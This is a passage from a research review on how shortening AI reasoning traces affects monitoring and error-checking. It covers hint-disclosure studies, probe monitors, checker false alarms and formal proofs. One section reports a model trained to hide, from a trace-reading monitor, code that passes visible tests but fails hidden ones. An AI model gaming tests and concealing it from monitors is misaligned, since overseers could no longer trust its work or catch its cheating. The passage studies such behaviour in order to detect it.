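| MacDermott and colleagues | penalty on word count | monitorability, controlling for accuracy | no consistent effect |
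| Kaufmann and colleagues | penalty above a set length | monitorability in toy tasks | lower |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | three methods | whether a monitor detects the cue's influence | little change, except under heavy shortening |
| Xiong and colleagues | limit on response length | whether a monitor detects the hint's influence | higher |

Different definitions of disclosure explain why the replication conflicts with Arora and Zanette, since both tested the same models, but they don't explain every difference between studies. The amount of shortening doesn't explain the rest either. In the replication, disclosure rose when Qwen3-4B's output was cut by about 85%, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that it fell on medical questions after a smaller cut.

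The type of cue may explain part of that. A model helping someone make a decision has reason to discuss that person's views, so their influence shows up in the trace. It can easily treat a colleague's diagnosis as evidence in a medical argument. The training methods also differ in how they control the trace's length during use. L1 sets the number of tokens for each question regardless of difficulty, whereas the replication's models chose their own length and could add a sentence about the hint.

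If a length penalty makes a model worse at reasoning, its traces may become harder to interpret because the reasoning is muddled, even if the model discloses as much as before. Controlling for accuracy separates this effect from reduced disclosure. But both effects matter to someone deciding whether to use the model, so the controlled result may make the penalty look safer than it would be in practice.

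Disclosure rates can also mislead because they cover only the answers that the hint changed. Suppose a hint changes 200 answers before training and the model discloses the hint's influence in 100 of them, a rate of 50%. If training makes the model more susceptible to hints, the hint might change 300 answers, with 165 disclosures. The rate would rise to 55%, but the number of undisclosed cases would also rise, from 100 to 135. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results on susceptibility show that this is a realistic concern, at least for medical cues.

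All the length-penalty experiments with reported model sizes used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The replicators considered Arora and Zanette's smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, too weak to be informative. Larger models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten, so a penalty might affect them differently.

### Shortcuts that cause mistakes

The LessWrong replication also includes a test involving real mistakes in a solution. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 runs. After training with a strong length penalty, it was right in 84.

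In about half of its 16 failures, the trained model considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. It chose this method at the start of the trace, so the penalty affected its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to go step by step, it went back to checking every word. The drop from 94 to 84 is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it can't be dismissed for a single task.

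The shortcut also leaves a checker with less to examine. If the trace lists every word, the checker can find "independant" and see that the model accepted it. If the trace contains only the claim that the third paragraph has no errors, the checker has to proofread the paragraph to test it. The trace still shows which method the model used, so a checker who knows the method is unreliable could reject the answer without finding the misspelling.

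In a coding task, the trace gave no such sign of an omission. The researchers asked models to move one method out of a class and return the complete revised code. The model whose traces had been shortened most often stopped where that method had been and left out everything after it. A language model reading the traces could not detect the decision to stop early. The missing code needed no changes, so the model had skipped only copying, and its performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need a change. A user who pasted the output over the original file would still have lost working code, and would have discovered the loss by comparing the two files, not by reading the trace.

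### Reasoning with no written trace

The shortest possible trace has no text. Ferreira and colleagues studied models that reason in hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model passes back to itself in place of words. They compared two such designs, CODI and SIM-CoT, with a model that writes out its steps and one that answers immediately. All four are based on the same 1-billion-parameter model.

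Here the hint was the correct answer. Some of the models made little use of it at first, and CODI's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the hint was present. The researchers so trained all the models further to rely on hints, then trained monitors to detect when a model had relied on one. Some monitors read text, while others, called probes, read the model's internal activity as it produced the answer.

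The table shows how well the monitors did on question sets they were not trained on. Each score is the chance that a monitor gives a higher rating to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | What the monitor reads | Arithmetic problems | Questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | steps and answer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
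| Written steps | internal activity | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | answer only | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| CODI | internal activity | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | answer only | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | internal activity | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | answer only | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | internal activity | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the type of task and access to the model's internals matter more. But the scores for the model with no reasoning show that a monitor can detect reliance on a hint without examining any derivation. The performance of SIM-CoT's probe also fell almost to chance on the social questions, so a probe that works on familiar questions may fail on new ones.

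When the hidden states were turned back into text, the output for arithmetic often included numbers from the right calculation, mixed with noise. For the everyday questions, the output was mostly unreadable, and SIM-CoT's own decoder produced the same uninformative pattern beginning with "People" for every state. A checker could not follow a solution from this text.

Detecting reliance on the hint also differs from detecting a mistake. Because the hint was always correct, every answer the probes were supposed to flag was right. To find wrong answers, developers would have to train a probe on examples of mistakes, and its score would not identify which inference had failed.

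On arithmetic problems, when the model that wrote out its steps had relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it had not. Someone checking the solution for errors would notice that contradiction without knowing about the hint. If the reasoning were hidden, they would have no written calculation to compare with the answer. On everyday questions, where the model can write plausible support for almost any answer, the researchers found a comparable mismatch in only 26% of cases.

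## When longer traces are harder to check

A longer trace can be harder to check because it gives the checker more sound steps to misjudge and more text to keep track of. Some traces are also long because the reasoning has gone wrong. Still, models range from writing no reasoning that a checker can read to writing thousands of words, and in the legibility study, weak checkers generally did better with the models that wrote more.

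### How false alarms add up

Suppose a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, and a solution fails if any step is flagged, as in the rule Guo and colleagues use. A correct solution of n steps then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps in a correct solution | Chance of passing with 1% false alarms per step | Chance of passing with 0.1% false alarms per step |
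|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

To pass correct 200-step solutions as often as correct 20-step ones, the checker would have to be ten times less likely to flag a sound step. Making it more lenient would help, but lenient checkers also accept more wrong steps.

The same arithmetic can make a poor checker look good. If one of the 200 steps is wrong, the checker has an 86% chance of flagging at least one of the 199 correct ones, so it will usually reject the solution even if it never notices the mistake. A test that scores only the overall verdict would count that rejection as a success.

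In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A checker that misreads one problem may reject a dozen steps in that solution and none in the next, so more correct solutions would pass than the formula predicts. Even so, error rates that seem tolerable on short solutions can become a problem on long ones. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a checker that wrongly rejected 11.4% of correct solutions to grade-school problems. If those solutions averaged five steps and errors were independent, a checker with the same error rate per step would reject about 70% of correct 50-step solutions. It would also need about ten times as many model calls, because it checks each step separately.

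### Finding errors in long traces

A checker that reads a whole trace at once doesn't accumulate false alarms in this way, but it may overlook more errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 raw traces from three early reasoning models. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. The researchers divided each trace into sections, one per subtask, with an average of 16 per trace. Graduate annotators marked the faulty sections, and checkers had to find all of them.

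| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1, averaged over traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |

The language models' F1 scores were markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which score one section at a time, varied less with trace length but had lower scores overall.

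This is fairly direct evidence that long traces are harder to check, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of problem difficulty. Harder problems tend to produce longer traces, and their errors may be harder to recognise at any length. A cleaner test would give checkers longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning.

The process reward models were poor at deciding which sections to flag but better at ranking them. A reader who checked only the five sections that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest would have found 83% as many faulty sections as the best possible choice of five.

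The checkers in the table are now old, but *When the Chain Breaks* reports a newer test on 13 DeltaBench traces, in which annotators judged 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim. With one prompt, GPT-5 found 65.8% of the faulty sentences, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. With a prompt adapted from DeltaBench's own, it found only 4.1% of the faulty sentences. The paper's tool, ReasonDiag, found 80.1%, but about seven in ten of the sentences it flagged were sound. Its logic check rejects any step that makes a small leap or relies on an unstated assumption, so some of these false alarms were probably ordinary gaps that a reader could fill.

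The newer labels also include mistakes that the model later corrected, which DeltaBench leaves out. Anyone checking a raw trace has to decide whether to count these mistakes. If a model writes x = 2 and forty lines later changes it to x = 3, a checker that flags the first value has found a real error, but not one in the final solution. Written solutions seldom contain such abandoned attempts.

Tests on AI agents also suggest that as tasks become more complex, accuracy falls more for finding where a mistake began than for judging single steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which uses records of agents working with tools, three versions of GPT-5.2 judged 70% to 75% of steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 61% of cases. On more complex tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 2.9% for judging single steps and by 16.8% for finding the first error.

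One likely reason longer traces are harder to check is that related steps can be far apart. *SymStep* (2026) gives an example in which a model works out that Adam is the engineer and, a few lines later, lists him as the teacher in its final answer. Most readers would notice the contradiction in a trace this short. If 200 lines separated the two statements, a checker would have to remember the first one or go back to find it.

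Long solutions also give models more chances to make mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps of the three models in Hard2Verify. More than half of its steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Errors in all three models' solutions tended to appear in the middle, so a reader who reads only the opening and the conclusion could easily miss them.

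### What long traces demand of people

Before building ReasonDiag, its developers surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Each read a faulty trace and tried to find the errors and their causes. Several found the trace too long and repetitive, and wanted a summary. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises because the reasoning branched or backtracked to make corrections. One of the four also complained of abrupt jumps between steps, so a long trace can be tiring to read and still leave out something the reader needs. Another user found the repetition helpful, and looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself.

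The finished tool shows a trace as a diagram, with suspected errors in red and lines linking each step to its premises. Sixteen people tried it on two faulty traces. One user started from the wrong answer to a 97-step calculation and followed the red lines back to the source of the error. In one subtraction, the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

Participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though many found the diagram cluttered where a lot of lines crossed. *When the Chain Breaks* concludes that the tool works better than plain text, but describes no group that had only plain text. The ratings show that people liked the tool, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors they found.

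In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time with an ordinary written trace and 85.2% with an interactive graph. Traces therefore seem to be hard to check partly because of their layout, which developers can improve without removing any reasoning.

### What the extra text contains

If the additional text in a long trace is mostly new inferences, a checker may need all of it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) examined this by turning traces from open-weight models into graphs. Each point is a claim about a logic puzzle, such as what a cell contains, and each link connects a claim to the earlier one it came from. They demonstrated the method on Tents, a grid puzzle.

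For solved puzzles, the study divided the number of claims involved in checking the solution by the number that led to it. This ratio rose with the number of tokens in the trace (r = 0.53), so longer traces tended to contain proportionally more checking. A separate measure of how directly the reasoning led to the solution had almost no correlation with length (r = −0.05).

A correlation of 0.53 means that length accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the ratio. The graphs are also imperfect, because language models extracted them. The researchers reviewed 200 of the extracted inferences and found 75.5% fully correct.

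Other studies also find a lot of rechecking in long traces. He and colleagues' annotators judged 27% of sections redundant, and about 68% of the models' reflections on their own work did not lead to a correct answer. *ELAIPBench* (2025) found that about half of the reasoning was self-checking, much of it restating the question and starting again. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), an analysis of 15,282 traces, found that reasoning training makes self-correction and admissions of uncertainty more common, but that other behaviours are more closely associated with correct answers.

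Models also seem to drop rechecking first when they write less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reasoned more briefly when a problem came with a long input. The part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, while the part after it shrank by 36.1%. As with early stopping, the missing text might have exposed a mistake.

Some repetition may be useful. Berdoz and colleagues found that traces that restated their claims more often were slightly more focused (r = 0.27). They suggest that recapping the main constraints helps keep the reasoning focused. Repetition might also save a reader from searching for a premise hundreds of lines back, though the study involved no human readers.

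### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Extra text can also persuade people without informing them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each answer came with one of three kinds of explanation:

- a long one, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model
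- a short one, with a median of 24 to 34 words
- a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]"

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. When long explanations were compared with short ones, the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it did not. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. The statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

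Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and those with short-answer questions were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how length affects readers who can't check what they read. A numbered derivation gives a competent reader more to check than a paragraph about why colliding carts share a velocity. However, many people who use these models are in the same position as the participants, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that even people who could check an answer do so only when it takes little effort.

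Later experiments fit this account, although they varied the presence or quality of an explanation more than its length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation but no sources, people answered correctly only 17.2% of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. One format it tested was an exception, because people found it helpful and made fewer mistakes with it.

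Long reasoning can also make a guess look like an established fact, so a reader who starts near the end of a trace may not see that the model was unsure. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. With more reasoning, the model repeated its wrong answers more often, frequently adding invented details. A ReasonDiag user noticed the same pattern in a trace about baseball statistics, where the model was unsure of a figure at first but later used it as though it were confirmed.

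Wordy mistakes can mislead automated judges too, but the effect depends on the judge. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the correct one of two computer-checkable proofs. All seven specialised judge models did worse when the wrong proof was verbose (0% to 22% correct) than when it differed only slightly from a correct one (16% to 44%). Most of the larger general models did better on the verbose cases. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, chose correctly in 60% of the verbose cases and 46% of those with only slight differences.

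### Unusual length as a warning sign

The length of a trace can help people detect errors without reading it, because models tend to write more when they get an answer wrong. Researchers measure how well length predicts errors using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen correct one. It would be 0.5 if length were uninformative.

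*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten datasets. On average, trace length predicted errors about as well as the confidence the models stated when asked. For the larger models, the sum of the two was the best predictor in 110 of 120 comparisons.

Harder problems produce both longer traces and more errors, but this only partly explains why wrong responses tend to be longer. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models' wrong attempts averaged 5,541 and 5,910 tokens longer than their right attempts at the same problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer in nearly all the models it covered. The pattern held well below the maximum length, so responses that ran out of tokens cannot fully explain it.

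The strength of the signal depends on the task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where length varies less. This difference may explain why studies disagree about where the signal comes from. Devic and colleagues found that it appeared only after reasoning training. In Althoubi's mathematics tests, models without such training showed it just as strongly, and one of them had the highest score on the main benchmark. Althoubi concludes that length is informative wherever it varies enough, and that most of the earlier datasets did little to make it vary in models without reasoning training.

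Length is less reliable for judging a single answer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, but the two groups overlapped heavily. In Althoubi's study, the signal was weaker outside the main benchmark for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, so a threshold that works on one kind of problem may fail on another. The relationship can also reverse, as *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found slightly better results with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 was 0.50 for its shortest quarter of traces and 0.58 for its longest.

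Counting words such as "wait" and "maybe" adds little information beyond trace length. For one model, the count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi controlled for length, because longer traces contain more of these words. On a set of mathematics problems, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found only slightly more of them per thousand tokens in wrong traces (6.7) than in correct ones (5.8).

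An unusually long trace is a reason to recheck an answer, but it doesn't show where any error is. Developers can use this signal even when the reasoning is hidden, because they can see from the bill how many tokens the model used.

Training for brevity could strengthen or weaken this signal. Many length penalties, including Arora and Zanette's, apply only to correct answers, which can make training more stable, according to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). If correct traces shrank and wrong ones did not, the difference in length would grow. But a model can't predict which of its answers will be right, so its wrong traces would probably shrink too. A fixed token limit or target would push both kinds towards the same length, leaving little difference to detect.

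No published study seems to have measured how well length predicts errors before and after such training. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Deng and colleagues, who found that the link between brevity and correctness weakened as length penalties took effect. This suggests that length does become a weaker sign of error, at least among attempts at the same problem.

### Two ways to shorten a long trace

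Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, judge a trace's efficiency, which needless restarts and rechecks reduce, separately from its effectiveness, which illogical shortcuts and unsupported claims reduce. A trace can have both kinds of fault, as complaints in the ReasonDiag survey about repetition and abrupt jumps suggest. Shortening it may fix one kind while making the other worse.

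Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people assess the reasoning behind 600 programming solutions. Incompleteness was the more common complaint, making up 44.5% of the problems they identified, mostly because the model had not considered unusual inputs. The traces averaged only about six steps, so there was less repetition to report. Cutting the number of steps by 10% to 30% often did not reduce the models' success on standard tasks, but it significantly reduced their success on hard ones.

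Deleting redundant steps from a trace should affect a checker differently from merging steps. Suppose a correct trace has 200 steps, of which 150 recheck earlier results and find nothing new. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, deleting those 150 raises the trace's chance of passing from 13% to 61%, and every inference is still there to examine. Merging each group of four steps into one line would also leave 50 lines, but the checker would have to reconstruct the inferences behind each one. The false alarm rate per line would probably rise above 1%, because sound lines would seem to skip steps, and wrong inferences would be easier to miss.

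## How to keep a short trace checkable

A length penalty that only counts tokens penalizes repetition and the inferences a checker needs alike. Some newer training methods are designed to distinguish the two, and other remedies change what the model writes or how someone checks it. Prompting a checker to look for missing premises and training against a weak verifier can also help, but with more false alarms or lower accuracy.

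### Penalising the steps that add least

In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the length penalty falls mainly on the parts of a trace that contribute least to the answer. Their method, SWAP, splits each trace into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, it calculates ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. The gain from chunk k is the change in ℓ:

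gain(k) = ℓ(k) − ℓ(k − 1)

The total penalty depends on how far the trace exceeds the median length of correct attempts at the same problem:

P = λ × (length − median length) / median length

Each chunk's share of P is proportional to exp(−gain/τ), so chunks with low gains receive most of the penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ sets how unevenly it is divided. A chunk also receives a reward if it raises ℓ above its previous peak. The example below uses invented gains for a 1,400-token trace, a median length of 1,000 tokens, and λ and τ both set to 1, so P is 0.4.

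| Chunk | Gain | Share of penalty | Penalty | Reward for progress | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 1.0 | 12% | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.95 |
| Restates the question | 0 | 34% | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Solves the equation | 0.5 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.5 | +0.42 |
| Rechecks the result | 0 | 34% | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |

On five mathematics benchmarks, SWAP cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, while accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the same kind of penalty evenly over the chunks gave equal accuracy but an average of 4,676 tokens, so SWAP removed about a quarter more text. When the researchers gave the step rewards too much weight, accuracy on the AIME fell sharply, which they take as a sign that training had begun to remove essential steps.

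But SWAP keeps the steps the model needs, and a checker may need different ones. If a model has already worked out a result internally, writing the derivation doesn't raise the probability of the answer, so the method treats the derivation as filler. In the manatee problem, the lines m = A + w and m = Q + w would probably have similar gains, since both give 16. A final recheck that could alert a reader to a mistake may have no gain.

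The chunks are also so large that GPT-OSS-120B's average trace on MATH, at 581 tokens, would contain fewer than two. Smaller chunks would protect individual inferences better, but the model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 86.5% to 83.6% with 150-token chunks.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy and length but did not test whether checkers could find errors in the shortened traces. Their even-penalty version would be a good comparison for such a test because it reached the same average accuracy.

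### Training the trace to predict the output

Another approach is to restore information that compression has removed. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the output that follows. They measure this with conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X), which is how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for a reader who already has the question X.

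To estimate this, the researchers sample several traces and outputs for the same question. They then compare how likely the model finds each output after its own trace with how likely it finds that output on average across all the traces:

reward = (1 / output length) × ln [p(output | question, own trace) / average p(output | question, sampled trace)]

Suppose one of four traces led to the one-token output "68". The model gives that output a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3, or 1.10. If the trace were so vague that "68" was equally likely after any of the four, the reward would be ln 1, or 0.

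The method caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given trace. Without that limit, the model could raise its reward by developing a code that other readers would not understand.

To test the method on short traces, the researchers compressed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning with the penalty from Li, Duo and colleagues that applies only when every attempt is correct. A judge model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

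| Questions | Score before compression | Score after | Loss recovered by the new training | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The recovery therefore used roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens that compression had saved. Accuracy also partly recovered. On the AIME, it had fallen from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the extra training raised it to 64.2%.

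The size of the recovery is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In an appendix, the retrained model scores 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 3.480 reported in the main text for the compressed model before retraining. The scores may come from separate runs of the judge, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

These ratings also don't show whether a checker would find more errors. A trace that only states "68" perfectly predicts an output of "68", so the reward doesn't require a derivation. If every sampled trace leads to the same output, the reward is close to zero however detailed the traces are. The objective should help a checker more when the output is a long solution, because a trace then has to contain more to predict it.

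Anwar and colleagues did test detection on a different problem, code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They started with a model that had learned to conceal this from a monitor reading its traces. The new training raised the monitor's detection rate from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changes to the output, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. This experiment measures whether a trace reveals cheating, which is related to, but different from, whether it reveals an honest mistake.

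### Keeping the full trace for auditors

A company that has the full trace can store it for auditors and show users a shorter version. This avoids the loss of accuracy that compression can cause, but it doesn't save any computation, and the company has to protect stored text that may contain users' private information. Auditors also still can't see steps that the model never wrote.

If the company audits only the stored traces whose short versions look suspicious, it will keep missing errors that don't show in the short versions. Suppose 40 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, and users flag 10 of those along with 20 correct ones. An audit of the 30 flagged solutions can find at most 10 errors. The other 970 solutions contain 30 errors, and a random sample of 97 would include about 3 of them. If the audit found those 3, the company could estimate that users had missed about 30 errors, three times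 as many as they caught.

Linking each line of the short version to the matching passage in the full trace would make the audit quicker. It would also expose any result in the short version that the full trace doesn't derive.

### Asking the model to expand a step

If no fuller trace exists, a checker can ask the model to explain a doubtful step. For the jacket, the checker might ask where the $8 came from. The model may reply that it took 10% of $80, which exposes the mistake. It may instead calculate the tax properly and get $6, which contradicts the original $8.

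The explanation may still differ from the original reasoning. The model writes it after the answer is fixed, and may be more likely to produce a convincing justification than an account of how it reached the answer. Anwar and colleagues note that even ordinary traces can be rationalisations written after the decision. In the manatee problem, a model that had added A and w could correctly report that m is 16 and then explain it as Q + w, because that is the derivation the problem calls for. The explanation would be valid, so the checker would not discover the mistake.

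How much this matters depends on what the checker wants to know. For a proof, a valid expansion may be enough, since it shows that the argument can be completed. Changing the problem is a better way to find out whether the model's method is reliable. For example, the checker can add one salivary gland per manatee and compare the model's new answer with the right one, without relying on the model's explanation.

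Expanding a step takes extra tokens and time, and the checker first has to notice that the step is doubtful. The checker may never question a line that merges several steps if its result looks plausible.

### Naming the premises of each step

A model can also write its steps briefly but state what each one uses. The faulty jacket working would look like this:

1. 25% × 80 = 20 (discount, original price)
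2. 80 − 20 = 60 (original price, line 1)
3. 10% × 80 = 8 (tax rate, original price)
4. 60 + 8 = 68 (lines 2 and 3)

The labels add a few words per line, and the third label shows the mistake, because the tax should be calculated from line 2. Labels would also help with the manatee problem, where a list of values without inputs hid the error. "m = 16 (A, w)" is nearly as short as "m = 16", and it shows the wrong input.

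The main evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who had models check each step against its premises alone. The table shows how accurately each model labeled the steps, first with all the earlier text and then with only the premises it had identified.

| Checker and problems | Wrong-answer solutions: all text | Premises only | Right-answer solutions: all text | Premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
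| GPT-4o, grade-school | 53.8% | 65.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, competition | 50.9% | 70.1% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, grade-school | 58.4% | 74.5% | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, competition | 55.6% | 70.9% | 96.2% | 77.9% |

Premise labels brought large gains on wrong solutions, but with them the checkers made many more mistakes on correct solutions to competition problems. Llama's accuracy on those correct solutions fell by 18 points. A team using premise labels would have to watch its false alarm rate, especially with a weaker checker.

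Much of the gain came from steps that are correct in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake, such as line 4 of the jacket working. Given all the earlier text, GPT-4o correctly labelled 13% of these steps in the wrong-answer solutions to grade-school problems. Premise links let a program follow each step back to its sources, and the figure rose to 45%.

The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples, they disagreed with 5 of its error labels. The study had models add premise links to ordinary solutions afterwards, which may not work for terse traces. A second model that adds links to the line "m = 16" will probably supply the right inputs, Q and w, whatever the first model did. The links are more useful if the model that solves the problem writes them as it works, although even then they may not match what it did internally.

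### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a checker can avoid reading the argument by using a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, does this with software. It would reject the step from x² = 5x to x = 5, however confident the accompanying text. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the written version is one line long.

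Writing a formal proof used to take a huge amount of work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of code, in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can verify their own results.

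On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, presenting solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Lean catches mistakes like sign errors. Still, the three withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because they all stem from one error. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that error was more likely than not to occur in one of those.

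Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. A reader who only checked that the code compiled would think that Lean had verified the main result.

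A wrong statement can be hard to spot. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof would pass. For example, the code might cover only n = 4, a case that Fermat himself proved.

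Checking the statement of an advanced result can be a large job in itself. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the ones for the exceptional groups. The proof must also compile, which for the Fermat proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

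Even when a Lean proof proves the right statement, it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI translating a flawed proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. Similarly, a reasoning trace can be invalid even when its answer is correct. A user who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written argument still has to check that step.

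Lean can also contain bugs. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that would have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. Running a second checker is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution, since the person who found the Lean bug showed that an attacker could exploit it together with a different bug in nanoda.

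DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and that a mass of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. Their objection is strongest as a point about understanding, because a formal proof can rule out errors without showing anyone why the theorem is true. But readers don't have to check a formal proof for errors, so they have more attention for formal statements and for manuscripts without code.

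This remedy is mostly unavailable outside mathematics and some kinds of software, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes, for example, a diagnosis or a business plan correct.

### A test with known errors

A team can find out how much detail its own checkers need by giving them the same errors at different levels of detail. It would start with solutions that contain a known error and a similar number of correct ones, then edit each into several versions:

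| Version | The faulty jacket solution |
|---|---|
| Full, with rechecking | the four lines, then a second calculation of the discount |
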